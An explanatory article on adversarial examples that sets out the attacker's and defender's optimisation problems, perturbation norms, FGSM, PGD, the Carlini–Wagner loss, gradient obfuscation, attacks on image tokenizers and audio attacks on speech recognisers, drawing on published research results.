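# Adversarial robustness across data types: one gradient method for continuous inputs, and embeddings and relaxations for text and graphs

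## Adversarial examples and the optimisation problem behind them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within set limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A model is adversarially robust to the extent that it still gives the right answer on such inputs. Most of the standard methods for finding these inputs, and for training models to withstand them, were developed for image classifiers. The same kind of failure also occurs in speech recognisers, text classifiers, malware detectors and models that take networks of people or documents as input.

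The best-known adversarial example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda and gave the result to GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google. The network had labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered picture "gibbon" with 99.3%, according to the caption in *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the picture. The noise changed each colour value by 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record and is too small for a person to see. To make the pattern, Goodfellow and colleagues calculated whether raising or lowering each colour value would push the network further from the right answer, and moved the value in that direction.

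### The attacker's problem

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, a list of numbers, and returns a probability for each possible label. Its parameters $\theta$ are the weights that training adjusts. A loss $L(f(x), y)$ measures how badly the output fits the correct label $y$. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $y$. The original panda image has a loss of 0.55. Once the model gives "gibbon" a probability of 99.3%, "panda" has at most 0.7%, so the loss is at least 4.96.

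The attacker looks for the permitted input with the highest loss:

$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f(x'), y)$$

Here $S(x)$, the perturbation set, is the set of changed versions of $x$ that the attacker may use. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer $t$, and so instead minimises $L(f(x'), t)$ over the same set. For some tasks, such as speech recognition, only targeted attacks are of much interest. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attacker gains little by making a speech recogniser write "test sentense" for "test sentence".

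The gradient of the loss with respect to the input makes the search practical. For each entry of the input, it gives the rate at which the loss rises when that entry increases slightly. Training already uses backpropagation to compute gradients with respect to the parameters efficiently. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) explains that the same procedure also gives the gradient with respect to the input. Anyone equipped to train a network can therefore attack it too. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on continuous inputs, takes repeated steps along this gradient and returns to the perturbation set after each one.

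Another version of the problem is to find the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Xu and colleagues define a model's robustness at $x$ as the size of that change. This gives a distance for each input, whereas the first version gives the worst loss for a distance chosen in advance. The first version leads most directly to a training method.

Any claim of robustness also needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and controls. An evasion attack changes an input at test time without changing the model, while a poisoning attack changes the training data and so the trained model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker has knowledge in between, such as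 the architecture but not the parameters.

White-box attacks assume that the attacker knows a great deal about the model. NIST's reason for studying them is that they test a system against the worst case, which need not be what real attackers do. In one case that NIST describes, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation.

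### Norms and budgets

For images, the perturbation set is usually everything within some distance of the original. The change is $\delta = x' - x$. Researchers commonly measure its size in four ways, and an input with only two numbers is enough to show how they differ. For example, one attacker might change $(0.50, 0.20)$ to $(0.53, 0.16)$, and another might change it to $(0.55, 0.20)$.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of $(0.03, -0.04)$ | Size of $(0.05, 0)$ |
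|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_0$ | number of entries changed | 2 | 1 |
| $\ell_1$ | sum of the absolute changes | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| $\ell_2$ | straight-line distance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $\ell_\infty$ | largest single change | 0.04 | 0.05 |

(Strictly, $\ell_0$ is a count, although it is usually called a norm.) The second change is smaller than the first under $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, equal under $\ell_2$, and larger under $\ell_\infty$. A model can therefore be robust under one norm and weak under another, so the budget $\epsilon$, which limits the size of the change, is meaningful only when the norm is specified. Given a norm and a budget, the perturbation set consists of all valid inputs $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$. An image with a pixel darker than black, for example, is not valid.

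Goodfellow and colleagues used the $\ell_\infty$ norm to explain why such small changes do so much damage. Take a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and each value can change by up to $\epsilon$, an attacker can raise the total by $\epsilon m n$ by moving every value in the direction that increases it. This shift grows with the number of values, even though the limit on each one stays the same. With $\epsilon = 0.007$ and $m = 0.1$, an input of 1,000 values allows a shift of 0.7, while an input of 150,000 values, roughly a small colour photograph, allows a shift of 105. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. The argument depends on the input having many values that can each change slightly, as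 images do.

### The defender's problem

Ordinary training picks the parameters that make the average loss on the data small. A defender wants the average *worst-case* loss to be small:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y) \right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem from above, and the outer minimisation is training. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) combines the two this way and traces formulas of this type to robust optimisation and the work of the statistician Abraham Wald. The formula covers earlier work on both attacks and defences. Attacks approximately solve the inner problem, and adversarial training, which trains a model on the worst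 inputs that an attack finds, is a way of solving the outer one.

If the loss is small even at the inner maximum, no input in the perturbation set fools the model. This guarantee depends on computing the maximum, but a network's loss has many local maxima as a function of the input, and a gradient attack climbs towards one of them. The loss it reaches is therefore a lower bound on the true maximum, so a model can look robust only because the attack was weak.

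Neither formula contains a term for the type of data. In *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems*, Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) define $x$ as "Input (Image, Video, Audio, or Text)" and write the same objectives for all four. NIST likewise calls its taxonomy of attacks independent of modality. The type of data matters only because the model needs the input as numbers and every member of $S(x)$ must be a genuine input of that type.

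### How each data type becomes numbers

An image is a grid of colour values, usually rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A sound recording is a list of air-pressure samples. The recordings that Carlini and Wagner attacked have 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit whole number. Both formats are discrete, with 256 levels for an 8-bit colour value and 65,536 for a 16-bit sample. But the levels are ordered and neighbouring levels look or sound almost the same, so an attacker can usually treat the values as continuous and round at the end.

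Tables can hold both continuous and categorical data. An income or a temperature behaves much like a pixel, but a column such as "occupation" holds categories with no order. A category is usually written as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros with a single 1 that marks the chosen entry; with three occupations, the second is $(0, 1, 0)$. Some systems also compute their table from another object. *URET* (Eykholt, Lee and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the object, such as a program file, from the features that a malware detector extracts, such as the file's length and the libraries it imports. That extraction step usually has no gradient, so an attacker can learn which features to change and may still have no file with those features.

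Text starts out as one-hot vectors, with one position for every word or token in the vocabulary. The model multiplies each vector by an embedding matrix to select one row, the embedding, which is a learned vector that represents the word. In *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) used embeddings of 256 numbers for a set of film reviews and observed that the set of one-hot vectors "does not admit infinitesimal perturbation". Norms on one-hot vectors also don't capture similarity in meaning. Any two different one-hot vectors differ in exactly two entries and lie $\sqrt{2}$ apart in $\ell_2$, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "Tuesday".

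Embeddings can be closer together or farther apart, but words with nearby embeddings need not have similar meanings. In a baseline model, Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", presumably because both adjectives go with the same nouns. Because a perturbed embedding generally corresponds to no word, and an adversary presumably cannot access the embedding layer, they proposed training on perturbed embeddings to make a classifier generalise better, and stated that they did not intend it as a defence.

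A graph consists of nodes and the edges that join them, such as scientific papers and the citations between them. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) represents a graph with two matrices. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of features per node, which in this paper are also zeros and ones. The attacker's budget limits the number of edits to the two matrices. A graph of 2,000 nodes has about two million possible edges, so even a budget of a few edits allows an enormous number of combinations.

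A graph neural network combines the two tables by passing messages along the edges. In the general scheme of Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, each node $v$ holds a vector $h_v$, which starts as its features. In every round the node adds up a message from each neighbour and then updates its own vector:

$$m_v = \sum_{w \in N(v)} M(h_v, h_w, e_{vw}), \qquad h_v \leftarrow U(h_v, m_v)$$

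$N(v)$ is the set of neighbours, $e_{vw}$ holds any features of the edge, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions. After two rounds a node's vector depends on its neighbours' neighbours. In the widely used graph convolutional network, the message is the neighbour's vector times a weight that has the adjacency matrix entry $A_{vw}$ as a factor, so this entry turns the message on or off.

Because of this, an attacker can change the label of one node by editing another. Evasion is also harder to distinguish from poisoning when a model labels the nodes of a single large graph, because the nodes to be labelled are usually already in the graph during training. Zügner and colleagues therefore consider a fixed model unrealistic in this setting and retrain theirs on the altered graph.

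### From image classifiers to sound, text and graphs

Attacks on learned classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST dates the earliest known instances to theoretical work of 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find inputs that fool a classifier. One of them, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, did so for deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest $\ell_2$ change to an image that made the network assign it a chosen label, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. They reported finding one for every network and sample they tried.

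More surprisingly, the examples carried over from one network to another. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, a smaller network misclassified 20.3% of the examples made for a network with two hidden layers. Random noise of a larger average size caused no errors in that smaller network. The effect was uneven, since the larger network misclassified only 6.6% of the examples made for the smaller one.

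Their search was slow, and a year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step along the sign of the gradient, which was fast enough to generate new examples throughout training. Training on such examples cut their MNIST network's error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues then trained against many-step PGD. Under the strongest attacks they tried, they kept 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs.

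Meanwhile, researchers were applying the idea to other inputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted the earlier attacks to networks that process sequences, and Miyato and colleagues applied the perturbation to text embeddings. Houdini, an attack on speech recognisers, could only steer them towards similar-sounding phrases, and its developers concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech than on images. Carlini and Wagner then optimised the waveform directly through the whole DeepSpeech recogniser and made it transcribe recordings as phrases of their choosing in every case they tested. They used the same gradient method with a more suitable loss and a stronger optimiser.

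Gradient-based attacks are harder to apply to graphs because edges are discrete. The formula for a graph convolutional network still makes sense when an entry of the adjacency matrix $A$ is 0.3, so the gradient with respect to $A$ exists. But a small step along it produces a fractional edge, which a real citation graph cannot contain. Zügner and colleagues, in what they describe as the first study of attacks on graphs with node features, wrote that gradient-based approaches do not suit discrete data, which is slightly too strong because the gradient can still be computed.

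Recent papers still separate continuous inputs from discrete ones. *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models* (2025) tested its attack on images, sound and text. The attack worked about as well on sound as on images, which the paper attributes to sound being continuous, while text remained a "discrete and highly constrained" case. *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) distinguishes attacks on pixels and waveforms from attacks on text, which edit tokens or use a relaxation, a continuous set that contains the discrete choices.

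The loss and the two objectives still apply when the input is a sentence or a graph instead of a photograph. A gradient is usually available too, at the embeddings or the adjacency matrix. But discrete inputs don't allow small steps, which image attacks rely on for the search, for the use of distance as a stand-in for "looks the same", and for the assumption that somebody could really submit whatever the attack finds. The remaining question is which parts of the problem have to change when the input is discrete and which can stay the same.

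## The gradient attack that continuous inputs share

Gradient attacks on continuous inputs all start from the same approximation. Close to an input $x$, the loss changes almost linearly, so a small change $\delta$ raises it by about

$$L(f(x+\delta), y) - L(f(x), y) \approx g \cdot \delta = \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker wants the $\delta$ that makes this sum as large as possible within the budget $\epsilon$, and the best choice depends on the norm.

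### The best single step

Under $\ell_\infty$, each entry has its own limit, so the attacker moves every entry by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Under $\ell_2$, the limit applies to the length of $\delta$ as a whole. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $g \cdot \delta$ is at most the product of the lengths of $g$ and $\delta$, and it reaches that maximum only when $\delta$ points in the direction of $g$. Under $\ell_1$, the limit applies to the sum of the absolute changes. Moving entry $i$ by one unit in the right direction raises the loss by $|g_i|$, so the attacker changes only the entry with the largest $|g_i|$. The last column shows the result for $g = (3, -4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$.

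| Norm | Best step | Rise in loss | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$ | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$ | $(0.1, -0.1)$, rise 0.7 |
| $\ell_2$ | $\epsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$ | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$ | $(0.06, -0.08)$, rise 0.5 |
| $\ell_1$ | $\pm\epsilon$ in the entry with the largest gradient, 0 elsewhere | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_\infty$ | $(0, -0.1)$, rise 0.4 |

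Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that an $\ell_p$ attack raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the $\ell_q$ norm of the gradient, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$.

The $\ell_\infty$ step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which produced the panda example. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) calls the $\ell_2$ step "Fast Gradient $L_2$." For logistic regression, where the score is a weighted sum of the inputs, FGSM finds the exact worst case. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they applied FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

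### Repeated steps and projection

A deep network's loss bends, so the gradient at $x$ can be a poor guide to the far side of the perturbation set. PGD therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. For $\ell_\infty$ the update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S(x)}\left( x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\right) \right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_{S(x)}$ is projection, which returns the nearest point of the perturbation set. Under $\ell_\infty$, projection just clips each entry. Suppose that a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 and a step size of 0.02. Two upward steps would take it to 0.54, and projection puts it back to 0.53. Under $\ell_2$, the attacker replaces the sign by the normalised gradient, and shrinks $\delta$ to length $\epsilon$ whenever it grows longer than that. Clipping to the range from 0 to 1 keeps the image valid.

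PGD usually starts from a random point of the perturbation set, and an attacker can restart it from several such points and keep the best result. Extra steps and restarts can lower a network's accuracy further. At $\epsilon = 0.3$, the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under a single 40-step PGD run, and 89% under 100-step PGD with 20 restarts. Their CIFAR10 network, with a budget of 8 out of 255 colour levels, kept 56.1% under FGSM and 46% under 20-step PGD.

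They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at maxima that were far apart but had very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD does. The experiment supports the conjecture for small image classifiers, but they acknowledge that it can't rule out isolated maxima with a much higher loss.

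### The Carlini–Wagner loss

PGD can also fail because of the loss it maximizes. A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When one logit is far above the rest, its probability is so close to 1 that small changes to the input barely alter it, and the gradient is nearly zero.

Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, had this effect. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the apparent robustness to very large logits. When they scaled the logits down and made two smaller changes to a standard attack, the attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images.

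In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner then built a loss directly from the logits $Z$. For a target label $t$, it is

$$\ell_{CW}(x') = \max\left( \max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa \right)$$

If the largest logit is 5 and the target's is 2, the loss is 3. The loss reaches zero when the target's logit equals the largest other logit, and a positive $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is larger by $\kappa$. For an untargeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the correct label's logit minus the largest other logit.

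Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest successful change instead of fixing a budget. Their $\ell_2$ attack solves

$$\min_\delta \; \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell_{CW}(x + \delta), \qquad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant $c$ weights progress towards the target against the size of the change. If $c$ is too small, the attack rarely succeeds, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. A binary search finds a value close to the smallest that works. To keep pixels valid without clipping, the attack expresses each one as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w_i) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimises $w$.

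The choice of loss made a large difference. With random targets on MNIST, the logit loss, which uses the margin between logits, always succeeded, with an average $\ell_2$ change of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but with a larger average change of 4.35. When the margin was computed from probabilities instead of logits, the attack reached the target in only 44% of cases.

PGD can also use the logit loss, although this doesn't always make the attack stronger. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 94.0% after 40 PGD steps with the logit loss and 93.2% after 40 steps with cross-entropy.

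The $\ell_0$ distance has no gradient to follow, so Carlini and Wagner ran their $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that contributed least, until only a small set of changed pixels remained.

### What the method needs from the data

Nothing in these derivations depends on $x$ being an image. Sound, sensor readings and numerical columns of a table can use the same procedure if four conditions hold:

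- A usable gradient reaches the input. The computation from the input to the loss has to be differentiable, or close to it, and the gradient has to point somewhere useful.
- Small steps stay valid. A pixel can go from 0.50 to 0.52, but an occupation can't be 2% of the way from nurse to pilot.
- Projection is cheap, because PGD does it after every step. Clipping takes one pass through the input. When the set consists of linked either-or choices, finding its nearest member can be a hard search problem in itself.
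- The true label stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Otherwise the attack may find an input that really has changed class, and the model is right to change its answer.

The last condition is easy to break even with images. Mądry and colleagues criticised a paper that reported 70% accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.7$, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. The largest safe budget also depends on the data. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so changes of 0.25 that would badly degrade a photograph leave the digits readable. For sound, the limit depends on what listeners can hear.

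### Why many inputs help the attacker

The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which many small changes add up, also depends on how large the weights are. Take a linear score $w \cdot x$ whose weight vector has $\ell_2$ norm 1. An $\ell_\infty$ change of size $\epsilon$ can move the score by $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, which is at most $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$ and equals it when all the weights have the same size. With $\epsilon = 8/255$:

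- a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $n = 150{,}528$ values, and the score can move by up to 12.2;
- a table row with $n = 20$ columns allows at most 0.14.

For comparison, if the inputs were independent and lay between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the score would be at most 0.5 for any $n$. Random noise changes the score much less than an attack does. If each entry moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.03 for any $n$.

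In the original argument, growth is proportional to $n$ because the average weight is fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that networks normally start training with smaller weights when a unit has more inputs, which reduces the growth to $\sqrt{n}$. They proved this for a broad class of networks at the start of training, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

Training could in principle remove the effect, so they tested whether it did, using CIFAR10 images enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels a side by copying pixels. After ordinary training, the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient still grew with $\sqrt{n}$, and vulnerability grew with it. Training against PGD weakened the dependence and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

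Copied pixels add inputs but no information, so this case differs somewhat from a real high-resolution photograph. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) instead shrank large images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks on three datasets and measured the mean squared change per pixel value (an $\ell_2$ measure, not an $\ell_\infty$ one) that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of images. For the most robust network at each size, the required change fell about sixfold from the smallest to the largest food photographs, and more than twentyfold when the task was to identify the AI system that generated a picture.

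The effect is in the direction the linear argument predicts, but its size doesn't quite match. The number of pixels grew 39-fold, and a linear model with a fixed gradient norm and a fixed margin would predict a 39-fold fall. On the food photographs, the same adversarially trained network design was the most robust at every image size, so a switch between designs can't explain the gap there. On the other task, the most robust design changed with image size, so the twentyfold figure partly compares different designs.

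In a rival explanation, the vulnerability comes from geometry rather than the network. In a cube with many dimensions, almost all the volume lies close to any region that fills a substantial fraction of it. If the images of a class were spread widely through the cube, nearly all of them would be close to a region that the classifier labels differently. Shafahi and colleagues proved a result of this kind for any classifier, assuming that no class is too concentrated.

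Real images don't seem to satisfy that assumption. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With their estimates, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example is negative, and therefore uninformative. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had also doubted that the data were the cause, since a sharper image ought to be easier to classify. There is good evidence that larger images are easier to attack, but the cause is still unsettled. The argument also gives some reason to expect that a tiny $\ell_\infty$ budget will do less damage to a small table, although it doesn't imply that the table is safe from larger changes.

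### Digital images are discrete too

An 8-bit colour value has only 256 levels, so strictly speaking an image fails the condition that small steps stay valid. This hardly matters at a budget of 8/255, because the attacker can move each value by up to eight levels in either direction, which leaves 17 choices for most values. Rounding to the nearest level moves a value by at most half a level, or one sixteenth of the budget. It can't exceed the budget, because both ends of the permitted range are valid levels. In the linear example with 150,528 values, rounding would take at most 0.76 off the score of 12.2, even if every error went against the attacker.

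Rounding becomes a problem when the attack is very precise. Carlini and Wagner found that it rarely affected FGSM at $\epsilon = 0.1$ but could spoil their own attack, which made much smaller changes. They fixed this by adjusting one pixel at a time among the valid levels, which worked in every attack they ran. Rounding a feature that can only be 0 or 1 can move its value by as much as 0.5, which may make the attack fail.

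### When the model blocks the gradient

A model can take continuous inputs and still contain a step that has no useful gradient. Rounding is the simplest example. Its output is constant almost everywhere, so its derivative there is zero, and backpropagating through it gives the attack no direction in which to change the input.

Several proposed defences contained such steps. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on blocking or corrupting the gradient. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

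Their main tool treats the two halves of the gradient computation differently. In the forward pass, which computes the output, the model runs exactly as built. In the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the blocking step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation. The simplest version, the straight-through estimator, uses the identity function as the replacement. If a preprocessing step $h$ returns something close to its input, then

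$$\nabla_x f(h(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z = h(x)}$$

The attacker computes the gradient at the processed input and applies it to the original. This gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps. Athalye and colleagues used this method to get past defences that compress images as JPEG files or reduce the number of colour levels. When they also replaced the step that blocks the gradient in the forward pass, the attack worked much less well or not at all. Against defences that add randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

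Thermometer encoding shows that a blocked gradient can make a defence look stronger than it is. This defence turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its developers attacked it with a method designed for discrete codes, and the model kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR10 at $\epsilon = 0.031$. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a continuous ramp in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to zero. When the developers combined the encoding with adversarial training, they measured 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

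Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of blocked gradients. For example, a one-step attack may do better than a many-step one, or an attack with an unlimited budget may still fail on some inputs. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that this is a mistake because the five signs don't cover every case.

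### A worked case: image tokenizers

Some recent models that handle both images and text include a step that blocks gradients, though not as a defence. This step, a discrete image tokenizer, converts a picture into a sequence of codes from a fixed list, much as a text tokenizer does with a sentence. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) describe *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* as the first study of how these systems respond to attack.

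The tokenizer first uses a neural network to turn the image $x$ into $T$ embeddings $h_1(x), \dots, h_T(x)$, then replaces each embedding with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. TiTok, one of the tokenizers tested, uses 128 embeddings per image and a codebook of 8,192 entries. Only the first step is differentiable, because in the second the nearest entry stays the same as an embedding moves, until the embedding crosses a boundary and the entry changes abruptly.

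One way round this is to attack the embeddings before the codebook comes in:

$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \sum_{i=1}^{T} \lVert h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x) \rVert_2^2$$

This attack needs no labels and no access to the codebook or the model that uses the codes. It can't start at $\delta = 0$, where the distance is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. Bhagwatkar and colleagues maximised the distance with APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They also attacked classifiers end to end, using a straight-through estimator at the codebook step.

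The end-to-end attacks severely reduced accuracy. The table shows percentage accuracy for the original tokenizers and for versions fine-tuned to resist the embedding attack at $\epsilon = 8/255$. FuseLIP is a model that matches images with text, Imagenette is a set of ten easy image classes, and UniTok is a second tokenizer.

| System and task | Tokenizer | No attack | $\epsilon = 2/255$ | $\epsilon = 4/255$ |
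|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuseLIP with TiTok, Imagenette | original | 93.6 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| | fine-tuned | 89.6 | 69.0 | 48.8 |
| UniTok, ImageNet | original | 67.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | fine-tuned | 58.3 | 40.3 | 23.6 |
| Language model with UniTok, questions about images | original | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| | fine-tuned | 59.1 | 47.1 | 39.4 |

The embedding attack takes less computation, and on image classification it was often nearly as strong. At 2/255 it also cut UniTok's accuracy on ImageNet to zero. It was much weaker when a language model had to answer questions about the image. On one set of questions, accuracy at 2/255 was 43.9% under the embedding attack and 14.4% under the end-to-end attack. Distorting the embeddings doesn't always destroy the information needed to answer a particular question.

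The number of changed codes was a poor measure of an attack's success. On the original TiTok models, even attacks that failed to change the final answer altered about 125 of the 128 codes on average. The distance between embeddings before the codebook step was also a better objective for APGD than the distance between the codes' vectors. FuseLIP's accuracy at 4/255 fell to 37.6% with the first objective and 49.0% with the second. The straight-through gradients were the same in both cases, but APGD also uses the loss value to choose its best attempt.

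For the fine-tuned versions, the researchers trained only the tokenizer's encoder, to keep the embeddings of attacked images close to the original ones. Training a whole classifier end to end gave higher robust accuracy on the task it was trained for, 79.4% on Imagenette at 2/255. But when they moved that classifier's tokenizer back into FuseLIP, accuracy on an image-retrieval task fell from 71.8% to 15.2%, even without an attack.

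The near-zero scores of the original tokenizers are conclusive because the attacks found actual failures. The scores of the fine-tuned tokenizers are upper bounds on their robustness, because an attack with approximate gradients can miss adversarial examples. In all these experiments, though, the attacker changes pixels, so every small step still gives a valid image and only the gradient has to be approximated. A straight-through estimator can supply a gradient for text too, but it can't turn a point between two word embeddings into text that a person could type.

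## Images, audio and time series

For continuous inputs, an attacker can keep the PGD loop and replace the loss, the perturbation set and the projection. The loss has to fit the model's output, which may be a label, a sentence or a forecast. The perturbation set has to contain changes that people would overlook in that kind of signal. The projection depends on the set, and if it is too hard to compute, the attacker can add a penalty to the loss instead.

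### Images

Most image attacks restrict the perturbation to a norm ball, but a patch attack restricts it to one small region of the image. The attacker may give the pixels in that region any valid colours but must leave the rest alone, so the budget is the region's area. Projection is still easy, since it only involves clipping the patch to the range from 0 to 1 and restoring every other pixel. People can see the patch, but it doesn't change what the rest of the picture shows. Patches also suit attacks on cameras, because an attacker can print one and place it in the scene, as Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) note in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*.

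Spatial attacks rotate or shift the whole image. They have only a few parameters, such as an angle and two offsets, so an attacker can try many combinations. Shifting a fine black-and-white checkerboard by one pixel changes every pixel by the maximum amount, but the image looks the same. Pixel norms are therefore a poor measure of how noticeable such changes are, and norms on sound and time series have the same problem.

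### Speech recognition: a new loss

An image classifier gives a probability for each label, but there are too many possible sentences for a speech recogniser to do the same. DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, divides each second of sound into 50 frames. For each frame, it gives a probability to every letter, the space and a blank symbol. To produce text, the decoder merges adjacent repeated symbols and then deletes the blanks. With "–" for the blank, "aab––b" becomes "abb".

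Many sequences of symbols produce the same phrase. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the loss used to train DeepSpeech, adds up their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CTC}(x', t) = -\ln \sum_{\pi \to t} \; \prod_i p_i(\pi_i)$$

The sum covers every sequence $\pi$ that reduces to the phrase $t$, and $p_i(\pi_i)$ is the probability of its symbol in frame $i$. Suppose there are two frames and the target is "a". The letter has probability 0.6 in the first frame and 0.5 in the second, and the blank has 0.3 and 0.4. The sequences "aa", "a–" and "–a" all reduce to "a", with probabilities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.15. The phrase therefore has probability 0.69 and a loss of 0.37. Dynamic programming computes the sum without listing the sequences. The result is differentiable, so the gradient reaches the waveform.

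Carlini and Wagner limited the loudness of the change in decibels, relative to the recording:

$$\mathrm{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10} \max_i |\delta_i| - 20\log_{10} \max_i |x_i|$$

The audio attack limits the perturbation $\delta$ in decibels relative to the recording $x$, which is an $\ell_\infty$ limit on a logarithmic scale. At −31 dB, the largest change is 2.8% of the recording's loudest sample. Under this limit, the attack minimises $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \mathrm{CTC}(x+\delta, t)$, where the second term includes the CTC loss for the target transcription $t$. Each time the attack succeeds, it lowers the limit and runs again, until it finds no solution.

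On 100 recordings with ten target phrases each, the average change was −31 dB relative to the original audio, roughly the difference between a quiet room's background noise and a person talking. Each extra letter in the target required a change about 0.1 dB louder. The attack could also make the speech recognizer transcribe five-second clips of classical music as speech, with an average change of −20 dB, or transcribe speech as nothing.

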